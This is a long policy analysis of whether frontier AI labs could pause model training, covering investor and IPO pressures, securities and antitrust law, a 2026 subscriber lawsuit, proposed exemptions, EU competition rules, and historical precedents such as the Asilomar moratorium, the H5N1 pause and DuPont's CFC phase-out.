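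Some of Anthropic's financing depends more directly on that growth. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The chipmaker Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay its chip rent, at 9 percent interest that accumulates rather than being paid in cash. If Anthropic had borrowed the full amount, about $1.9 billion in interest would accumulate during a six-month pause, while the next model earned nothing. Broadcom and Google also own shares in Anthropic, but Zinner notes that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has used those rights to press Anthropic.

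A high share price also puts pressure on a lab not to pause. Anthropic began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors pay such a price for future models, which a training pause would delay. They had already seen growth slow in that quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

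The share price also affects the people who would have to agree to a pause. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so most of their holdings still depended on the later price. The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and fell to $88.91 the next day. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth some $21 billion at that price. A further 10 percent fall would cost each of them about $2.1 billion on paper, or about $430 million on the shares they plan to keep, since they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The pledge weakens the founders' personal motive to race, but most employees have made no such pledge, and a rival can offer them stock that has not fallen.

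### What a listing changes

A stock listing adds the risk of securities suits, which concern what a company tells investors rather than whether it pursued profit. A pause does not by itself break securities law, but hiding one could. Suppose a lab had already planned a long training pause when it sold shares, and left this out of its prospectus. Buyers could sue over the omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If the price fell from $83 to $70 because of the omission, they could claim up to $13 a share. On an offering the size of Anthropic's, with roughly 980 million shares, that would be nearly $13 billion.

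Investors who sue over statements made after the offering usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A lab can greatly reduce both risks by saying early that it may delay models for safety, and by promptly announcing any decision to pause. Anthropic's warnings in the S-1 therefore protect its freedom to pause as well as its finances. Investors can still sue, however, and even a weak case takes up executives' time.

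The same rules could also make a pause easier for rivals to believe, which matters in an assurance game. A private company that falsely announces a pause mainly risks its reputation, while a listed company that misleads its investors about one also risks lawsuits and government penalties. Its announcement is still less credible than an inspection by an embedded evaluator, because a vague statement can conceal a great deal without being false.

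### Permission or a reason?

Special corporate structures mostly give a lab permission to pause. OpenAI's directors may ignore the cost to stockholders when safety is at stake, and Anthropic's public investors cannot vote out a board that delays a model. The law already gave directors much of this freedom, but these structures make it safer for them to use.

Special corporate structures can also give a lab part of a reason to pause, by putting people in charge who count harm to the public. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But a lab that expects its rival to race would still race, and no trust or foundation can change what a rival does. Anthropic's S-1 is consistent with this. Anthropic has perhaps the most elaborate protection from investors, yet it told investors in the filing that it would lose if competitors automated research and it did not.

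OpenAI and Anthropic are also the two labs that disclosed training pauses in 2026, but this is weak evidence that their structures helped. Both acted after incidents with their own models, and both presented the halts as company decisions, not as orders from the Trust or the Foundation. Two labs are also too few to separate the effect of a structure from the beliefs of the people who chose it. A clearer test would be a case in which a chief executive wanted to release a model and a committee or trust wanted to block it. The events of 2023 suggest that the result would depend less on the charter than on which side the staff took.

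## May competitors lawfully agree to pause?

A board can stop its own lab's training, but antitrust law may bar it from promising a rival that it will. The law protects competition between companies, so agreements between competitors are suspect even when their motives are good. Directors have to consider this because they are not allowed to knowingly lead their company into breaking the law.

Agreements between competitors are suspect for good reason. Two gas stations on the same corner would both earn more if neither cut its prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. Antitrust law is designed to keep them in this prisoner's dilemma because drivers benefit. Two labs that promise each other to slow down are getting out of the same kind of dilemma, but if their models are dangerous enough, the public benefits from the agreement.

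### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. All three require at least two parties, so a lab that pauses by itself does not violate Section 1. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) therefore sees little legal risk in a unilateral pause. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's training halts did not violate Section 1 if each company decided alone.

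An agreement need not be in writing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter addressed to all of them, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy even though no witness had described a deal among them. The Court considered it enough that each distributor knew the plan depended on the others and joined in.

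Similar behavior alone does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an agreement rather than to separate reactions to the same market. One such fact is conduct that would make no commercial sense for a company acting alone. This creates a risk for labs in an assurance game, where a lab benefits from pausing only if its rivals are likely to pause too. If a lab has said publicly that it cannot stop alone, and then stops in the same week as its rivals, a plaintiff can cite the statement as evidence of an agreement. The lab would need another explanation for stopping, such as an accident with its own model.

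### Illegal in itself, or open to argument

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court chooses between two standards. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, are illegal per se, which means the court will not hear justifications for them. Judges presume that these agreements harm buyers because they nearly always do. The Justice Department can also prosecute them as crimes, and executives may go to prison.

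A coordinated pause looks like a limit on output. Competitors agree to withhold products they would otherwise sell, and customers pay the same monthly fee for older models. A training pause limits output less directly, by delaying the next year's products.

The per se rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn a cap on the number of televised college football games, because teams cannot sell a game at all unless they first agree on rules. It still struck down the cap under the more lenient standard. Felstead notes that courts may also decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. This second exception helps the labs more than the first, since a lab can build and sell a model without any agreement with its rivals.

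The more lenient standard is the rule of reason, which courts apply to most agreements. It usually has three stages, which might go as follows for a six-month pause:

1. The plaintiffs show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by delaying better models.
2. The labs show that it also has benefits for competition, such as more reliable products.
3. The plaintiffs show that the labs could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way, perhaps by sharing test results while each chose its own release dates.

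If the plaintiffs fail at the third stage, the court weighs the harms against the benefits. The labs' natural reply at the third stage is that they face a collective-action problem, in which no lab will test for long enough alone because it would fall behind its competitors. But that argument comes close to blaming competition for the danger, which the Supreme Court has refused to accept as a defense.

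### The engineers' defense

The Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for limiting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had selected an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided by passing the Act that competition is good for buyers, and judges applying the rule of reason could not reopen that question for one industry.

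The parallel with AI is close, since both groups say that competition makes their members cut corners and that outsiders may die as a result. But Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is "different in kind." The possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab, so a court might look more favorably on pauses that follow a failed test under outside monitoring.

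Harm to outsiders doesn't by itself distinguish a pause from the engineers' ban, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. The design of the restraint might distinguish them, since the ban covered simple and complicated projects alike and had no end date, whereas a pause could apply to one dangerous capability and end when the labs had dealt with it. That would make the pause a more reasonable restraint, but its benefit would still be safety, not competition. A lab's lawyers would probably have to argue that the pause improves the product or keeps a disaster from destroying the market. No court has ruled on such an argument about frontier AI, and few general counsels would want their lab to be the first to test it.

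### One scheme, four degrees of risk

The legal risk of a pause depends heavily on its details. Most of the five steps in Coordinated Pausing, a scheme Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, are harmless in themselves. A lab can have its models tested, stop work on one that fails and withhold related research without any agreement with its rivals.

The legal problem starts with the third step, when other developers pause too. If they have promised to do so, one lab's failed test reduces the output of all of them. The fourth step, investigating the danger and adding precautions, looks like ordinary safety research. The fifth sets the conditions for resuming, which determine how long customers must wait.

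Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The table ranks them from the least to the most exposed, following Felstead's analysis.

| Version | What a lab promises | Why rivals might believe it | Exposure under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Nothing, since it obeys a law | Penalties for disobeying | None |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public expects it to pause | Public pressure | Low |
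| Shared auditor | To pause when the auditor reports that its own or another lab's model has failed | One auditor tests every lab | Substantial, but with an argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | To test, notify the other labs and pause, under a contract with them | A contract, outside tests and a duty to notify | Highest, with a real risk of per se illegality |

Using a shared auditor might still count as an agreement between competitors, even if each lab signs only with the auditor. Each lab knows that its rivals have signed the same terms and that the scheme works only if they do. The film distributors in 1939 were in a similar position. An independent auditor with objective tests would still help the labs argue for the rule of reason. Felstead also suggests exploring whether the auditor could qualify as a standard-setting body, since federal law already guarantees such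 bodies review under the rule of reason.

In every row of the table except the first, making a pause more effective also increases the legal risk. Felstead points out that commitment, a duty to notify, verification and consequences for cheating all make a pause more effective, but also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The labs can reduce the legal risk by making their promises vaguer, but then rivals have no reason to trust them. Labs that want a pause to last therefore need documents that a plaintiff would seek as evidence.

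Some proposals for conditional pauses also involve an agreement between competitors. A pledge that takes effect once enough labs have signed becomes an agreement at that moment, even if the text avoids the word. OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, which OpenAI could decide to do unilaterally. But the Charter also promises to start assisting that rival, and the rival would presumably have to consent. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that carrying out the clause might be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

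Irving's version, in which a lab stops first and resumes if nobody follows, is safer but still carries legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a separate ban on unfair methods of competition, and it has used that ban against companies that only invited a rival to collude. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, of using a call with stock analysts to propose an end to a price war with its only major competitor. Valassis settled, so no court ruled on whether the invitation was illegal. A lab can reduce this risk by announcing what it is doing and why, and by being careful about spelling out what it expects from its rivals in return.

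Embedded evaluators raise fewer legal problems if each lab admits them on its own initiative, but the risk also depends on what they report. Future release dates and product plans are sensitive because they can help competitors collude without a formal deal, and Felstead warns that access to a rival's unreleased model might reveal similar information. An evaluator who confirms only that a lab is keeping its commitments therefore creates less legal risk.

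### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, in a dispute over these rules, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI company and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. Their complaint alleges that the companies agreed to slow down together and that this would reduce the value of a subscription, as reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

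The main evidence is public. On September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for an industrywide slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs say the coordination had begun by July, when employees of several labs signed "Pacing the Frontier." They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

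In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting to provide confidence in its safety. A plaintiff can use Amodei's remark to show that Anthropic knew of the legal risk, although the remark also suggests that he did not think the companies were free to make a deal yet.

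The July statement is the weaker evidence because employees signed it, not their companies, and it asked the US government for help. Since a 1961 case about railroads and truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The exchange of September 12 is more useful to the plaintiffs, because *Interstate Circuit* allows a court to infer an agreement from an open invitation and the responses to it. However, the film distributors in that case had acted on the letter, and the plaintiffs here would have to show that the AI companies accepted a plan and did not merely praise it.

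Later events do not obviously help the plaintiffs. OpenAI and Anthropic each had incidents of their own that could explain why they paused training, and OpenAI released two new models in the week after the plaintiffs sued. The plaintiffs would also have to prove what a subscription would have been worth without the alleged deal. News outlets do not appear to have reported any ruling by early December 2026.

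Even a weak antitrust case can deter labs, because a successful plaintiff receives three times the actual loss. Suppose a joint pause cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. Their loss would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials approve of the pause. As Felstead observes, a lab's general counsel has to consider years of litigation even if the lab would win.

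### Ways to make a joint pause lawful

The quickest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce federal antitrust law. In 2000 the agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in which they promised not to challenge most collaborations whose members held 20 percent of the market or less, or research ventures that faced at least three independent rivals. These protections would have done little for frontier labs, which are few and large. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 but have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But the guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs, and the next administration could withdraw them.

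Labs could also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department. Under its business review procedure, the department considers proposed conduct and says whether it intends to bring a challenge. The procedure would suit a pause with a defined trigger, auditor and end date. But the labs would have to agree on a draft before they knew the department's answer, and a favorable letter would not stop subscribers from suing.

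The research-cooperation statute, formally the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, also offers protection in private suits by guaranteeing the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures. Members that notify the government face only actual damages, which would cut the award in the subscriber example from $1.8 billion to $600 million. Joint safety tests and shared benchmarks would probably qualify, but a pause probably would not, because the statute excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, along with most limits on their separate research. Felstead proposes amending the statute to cover pauses that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and it could start only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.

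Congress already exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would treat AI similarly. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect organizations that exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks in good faith. Those risks include the theft of a model's weights and attempts to copy its abilities by querying it systematically. According to PolicyRisk's *S5105* (2026), companies would have to prove their good faith in court, and the attorney general could still seek an order to stop them.

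Google endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), but the bill probably would not cover a pause. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it would not permit price-fixing, market allocation or "similar core antitrust violations," and an agreement to limit output may well be one of those. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in the House in June, comes much closer to what a coordinated pause needs, because it would protect exchanges of information for coordinating strategies that reduce AI security risks through delay.

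Neither route is secure. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had won a narrow AI exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. By September, the fight over AI safety had made the subject far more contentious. The cyber law that serves as the model is temporary, and in November banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend it through 2035, according to *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Labs that relied on a temporary exemption could lose their legal protection in the middle of a pause.

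A statute ordering labs to stop at certain danger levels would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind a lab that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Felstead considers it the least likely remedy in the near term.

### The case against an exemption

Opponents suspect that the labs want permission to collude. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as digging a moat, meaning a barrier against new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation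 and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, even though he had objected when the agency withdrew its collaboration guidelines.

Suspicion of a joint training pause is reasonable even if the labs are sincere. The pause would let them keep selling their current models while spending less on developing new ones, which is roughly what a cartel would want. An outsider could not easily tell whether the labs had paused for safety or for profit, and the labs themselves would decide how much danger justified a pause.

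Specialists are somewhat less hostile to cooperation than the politicians. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent even the agencies from weighing safety against competition, and that a law could quickly become obsolete. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown they would not remove the risks themselves.

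Labs may also need an antitrust exemption less than they say, at least for talking to each other. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without any waiver. These points count heavily against a broad exemption, but they don't solve the problem of an enforceable pause. Under current law, labs can share a test result with modest risk, but they cannot safely promise each other to pause because of it.

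### The difference in Europe

An American exemption would not protect the labs in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so companies can break it by coordinating without a firm deal. Its examples of forbidden conduct include limiting technical development, and a training pause fits that description fairly well. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though the carmakers had not fixed any prices.

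European law has no exact equivalent of the per se rule, so companies can defend any agreement by proving that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A separate regulation exempts many joint research projects in advance, but generally not those that limit output.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, some benefits to society can also count in favor of a sustainability agreement if the people who benefit are largely the same as the customers it harms. A lab could argue by analogy that the people who would wait longer for a new model are among those a catastrophe would harm. The Commission has not said whether it would extend that reasoning to AI safety, and it can fine a company that guesses wrong up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

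## What do voluntary halts in other fields show?

In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey to explain why people may want a rule requiring something they would not do alone. Most professional players then went without helmets, although a blow from a stick had fractured the skull of Ted Green of the Boston Bruins in 1969. A helmet slightly restricts a player's view, and some players thought it made them look timid, so a player who wore one when others did not gave up a small edge. Schelling quoted a player who admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but did it because the others did and thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Such players would vote for a helmet rule but play without helmets until it passed. The National Hockey League required helmets in 1979, though only for new players, and the last veteran without one retired in 1997.

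A lab that asks for regulation but will not stop alone may be in the same position. But a helmet rule in hockey is easy to enforce, because officials can see a bare head and the league can keep the player off the ice. Scientists and companies have tried to restrain themselves in harder conditions. Their results depended on who could abandon the restraint, what they would gain by doing so, whether others would notice, and what enforced or ended the restraint.

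### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA technology joins genes from different organisms and lets a living cell, often a bacterium, copy them. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She gave up the experiment after another biologist warned that the bacteria might spread cancer genes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how this early unilateral restraint led Berg's group to lose the credit for being first to clone genes. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, copied frog genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who belonged to other laboratories. Berg learned of the work only afterwards.

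The next halt covered the whole field. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume the research under strict guidelines. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg recalled that everyone had observed the moratorium, even though many scientists disliked it.

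The voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments lasted only seven months, and the conditions were favorable. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), few laboratories could do the experiments, and basic research of this type depended on public funds. The main reward for cheating was scientific credit, which a researcher could claim only by publishing the result and so revealing the breach. The scientists also preferred to write the rules before anyone else did.

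Commercial interests grew quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. That year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that did not bind privately funded work. In early 1977 a university team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the team kept working with the resulting bacteria after discovering the breach, though it eventually destroyed them. Genentech lawfully avoided the restrictions on natural DNA by building an insulin gene from chemicals, and it won the race.

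The insulin race resembles frontier AI more closely than the moratorium does. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well for later controversies, partly because many involve economic self-interest. He also noted that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The halt therefore probably prevented no disaster, but it did little harm. The NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978 as the evidence improved.

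Influenza researchers stopped for longer. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among humans. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Fouchier acknowledged that they were worried that a government might stop the work. US agencies that funded the research said they would abide by the pause too, so a laboratory that relied on their grants had little to gain by breaking it.

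The pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted 369 days, about six times as long as planned. The researchers had allowed time for discussion but had not defined what would count as a satisfactory result. After a meeting in February, the World Health Organization recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had clarified the safety conditions. By October the leading researchers were impatient. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, argued that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide, and that scientists with their own government's approval should resume.

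When the voluntary pause on H5N1 flu research ended in January 2013, some rivals could restart before others. Fouchier expected to resume within weeks, but Kawaoka, who relied on NIH money, had to wait for new American rules (MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* (2013)). The biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to end the pause premature because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits (CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)).

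In October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two other types of virus more dangerous. That pause lasted until December 2017, about three times as long as the voluntary one. But even the government's 2024 policy covers only government-funded research (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). A similar rule would have little effect on frontier labs, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

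### A chemical industry code without penalties

Responsible Care is a better guide to what companies do when they police themselves. The main American chemical trade association created the program in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry, whatever an individual company's record. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no pollution targets. Companies chose their own goals and graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

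King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used government data for 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. The analysis had three main steps:

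1. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol.
2. It estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.
3. It combined the plants' scores for each company and compared how fast members and nonmembers improved from year to year.

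Members were dirtier than similar companies in 1990, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis, which in effect looked for changes when companies joined or left. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the program slowed its members' improvement, but they found no evidence that the program sped it up. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. The industry improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not.

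The statistical models behind this result explained little of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The data also exclude accidents, which were part of the reason for the program. Still, the likely explanation is that a company with a poor record could join to improve its image and then do little. One board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association was lenient partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

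The labs' safety frameworks have a similar weakness, since each company sets its own thresholds and largely judges its own compliance. The chemical industry at least had public emissions records that let outsiders measure the results. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programs usually have outside compliance checks and some means of coercion, such as the threat of government regulation.

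### Nuclear plants as hostages of one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a presidential panel, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO evaluates plants, trains staff and analyzes problems. At its yearly conference for senior executives, chief executives see a ranking from best to worst performers in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

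The owners had a strong reason to care about the safety of one another's plants, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his study of the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. Wallace (2011) reports in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that companies canceled 100 planned plants after the accident and that regulators issued no new license for 32 years. Rising costs and weak demand for electricity had also hurt the industry, so the accident does not explain every cancellation. A second meltdown could have led regulators to close reactors whose owners had done nothing wrong, and federal law made all the owners share the cost of a large accident at any one plant.

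Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not normally lose customers to a neighboring utility. INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator. It twice shared its assessments with the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The commission also tightened its own rules after 1979, so the improvement was not all due to INPO.

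Frontier labs could copy the closed ranking fairly easily, perhaps using embedded evaluators' reports. The ranking would put pressure on a careless chief executive without telling the public how to exploit a lab's weaknesses. But a lab that accepted a long delay to improve its rank could lose customers, as a utility would not, and no American regulator has a comparable power to shut down a lab's training.

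### How DuPont came to support a ban

In the 1970s and 1980s the chemical company DuPont faced both a shared danger and foreign competitors. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol sprays, with nearly a quarter of global capacity. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if "credible research" demonstrated a significant threat, and it lobbied against regulation while that research continued.

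The United States then restricted CFCs in aerosols on its own. Maxwell and Briscoe report in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market as a result, while European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. It stopped funding work on substitutes in the early 1980s, when the scientific case against CFCs seemed weaker and the political pressure had eased.

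In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would seriously deplete ozone. The company also expected stricter American rules, which would again have put it at a disadvantage. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve production by 2000. In March 1988, within days of new evidence that ozone was already declining over the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

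DuPont said the science had driven its decisions. Maxwell and Briscoe do not dismiss this but stress that CFCs had become a low-profit business. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it was well placed to develop them. Customers would pay such prices only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. A treaty could therefore make restraint profitable if its terms gave European producers no advantage, and DuPont's support depended on that condition. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made it harder for a producer to escape the limits by moving there.

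The profits were smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that did not need its chemicals, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs. But by then the company had committed to the phase-out, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Who could break ranks | What they would gain | How others would know | What enforced or ended the restraint |
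|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey helmets | Any player | A slight edge | By looking | A league rule |
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories | Scientific credit | Publications | Peer pressure and public funders, until guidelines replaced the halt |
| Influenza | A few specialist laboratories | Scientific credit | Publications | Funders, until the researchers ended the pause |
| Chemicals | Well over 100 members | Lower costs and a better image | Emissions data | Almost nothing |
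| Nuclear power | Any plant owner | Lower costs | INPO's evaluations | Peer pressure, backed by a regulator |
| CFCs | A few large producers | Their rivals' sales | Production and trade data | A treaty |
| Frontier AI | A few American labs and their Chinese rivals | A possible lead in the most valuable new industry | Product releases, but rarely training | No common rule on speed |

For now, a handful of companies could slow frontier AI development considerably, so the number of companies is not the main obstacle to a pause. The leading labs are about as few as the large CFC producers were, and the labs' chief executives know one another. A pause would become harder to organize if smaller developers caught up by copying published methods or downloading open models.

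Secrecy is a bigger problem. A lab can benefit from a model that nobody outside knows about, whereas a biologist who cheated had to publish to benefit. Inspectors could partly solve this, as they did at nuclear plants. But labs would be harder to inspect than reactors, which stay in one place and do much the same thing every year. A lab can move a training run between data centers or describe it as a different type of research. A company with a strong motive can also quickly find a method that the rules do not cover, as Genentech did with its synthetic gene.

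There is also far more money at stake in AI. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product, and Anthropic alone now takes in many times that amount every quarter. DuPont hoped new chemicals would make a CFC ban more profitable, but nobody has yet found a substitute that would do the same for slower AI development. The closest equivalent to DuPont may be a lab that already has the best security and testing, since it would spend less than its competitors to meet strict standards. Such a lab would have a selfish reason to support regulation, and its rivals would distrust its motives, as European producers distrusted DuPont's.

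An accident at one AI lab could damage them all, but so far customers have not punished labs for accidents. Within two months of disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was turning new subscribers away from its $200 plan. A more serious accident could change that, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. A code written in response would still need outside checks and penalties, because the voluntary code that the chemical industry adopted after Bhopal, Responsible Care, did not measurably speed up its members' progress.

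Fear of outside rules also encouraged restraint in all five fields outside sport. Biologists wanted to regulate themselves before politicians did, and DuPont preferred a treaty to stricter rules at home. AI labs face less of that pressure while the US government opposes slowing down. If only the US limited training, Chinese developers could gain ground, as European chemical companies did when the US restricted aerosols.

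## What did the 2026 calls for a coordinated slowdown produce?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the main developers, and the signatories asked governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. No lab paused, and no government imposed a pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

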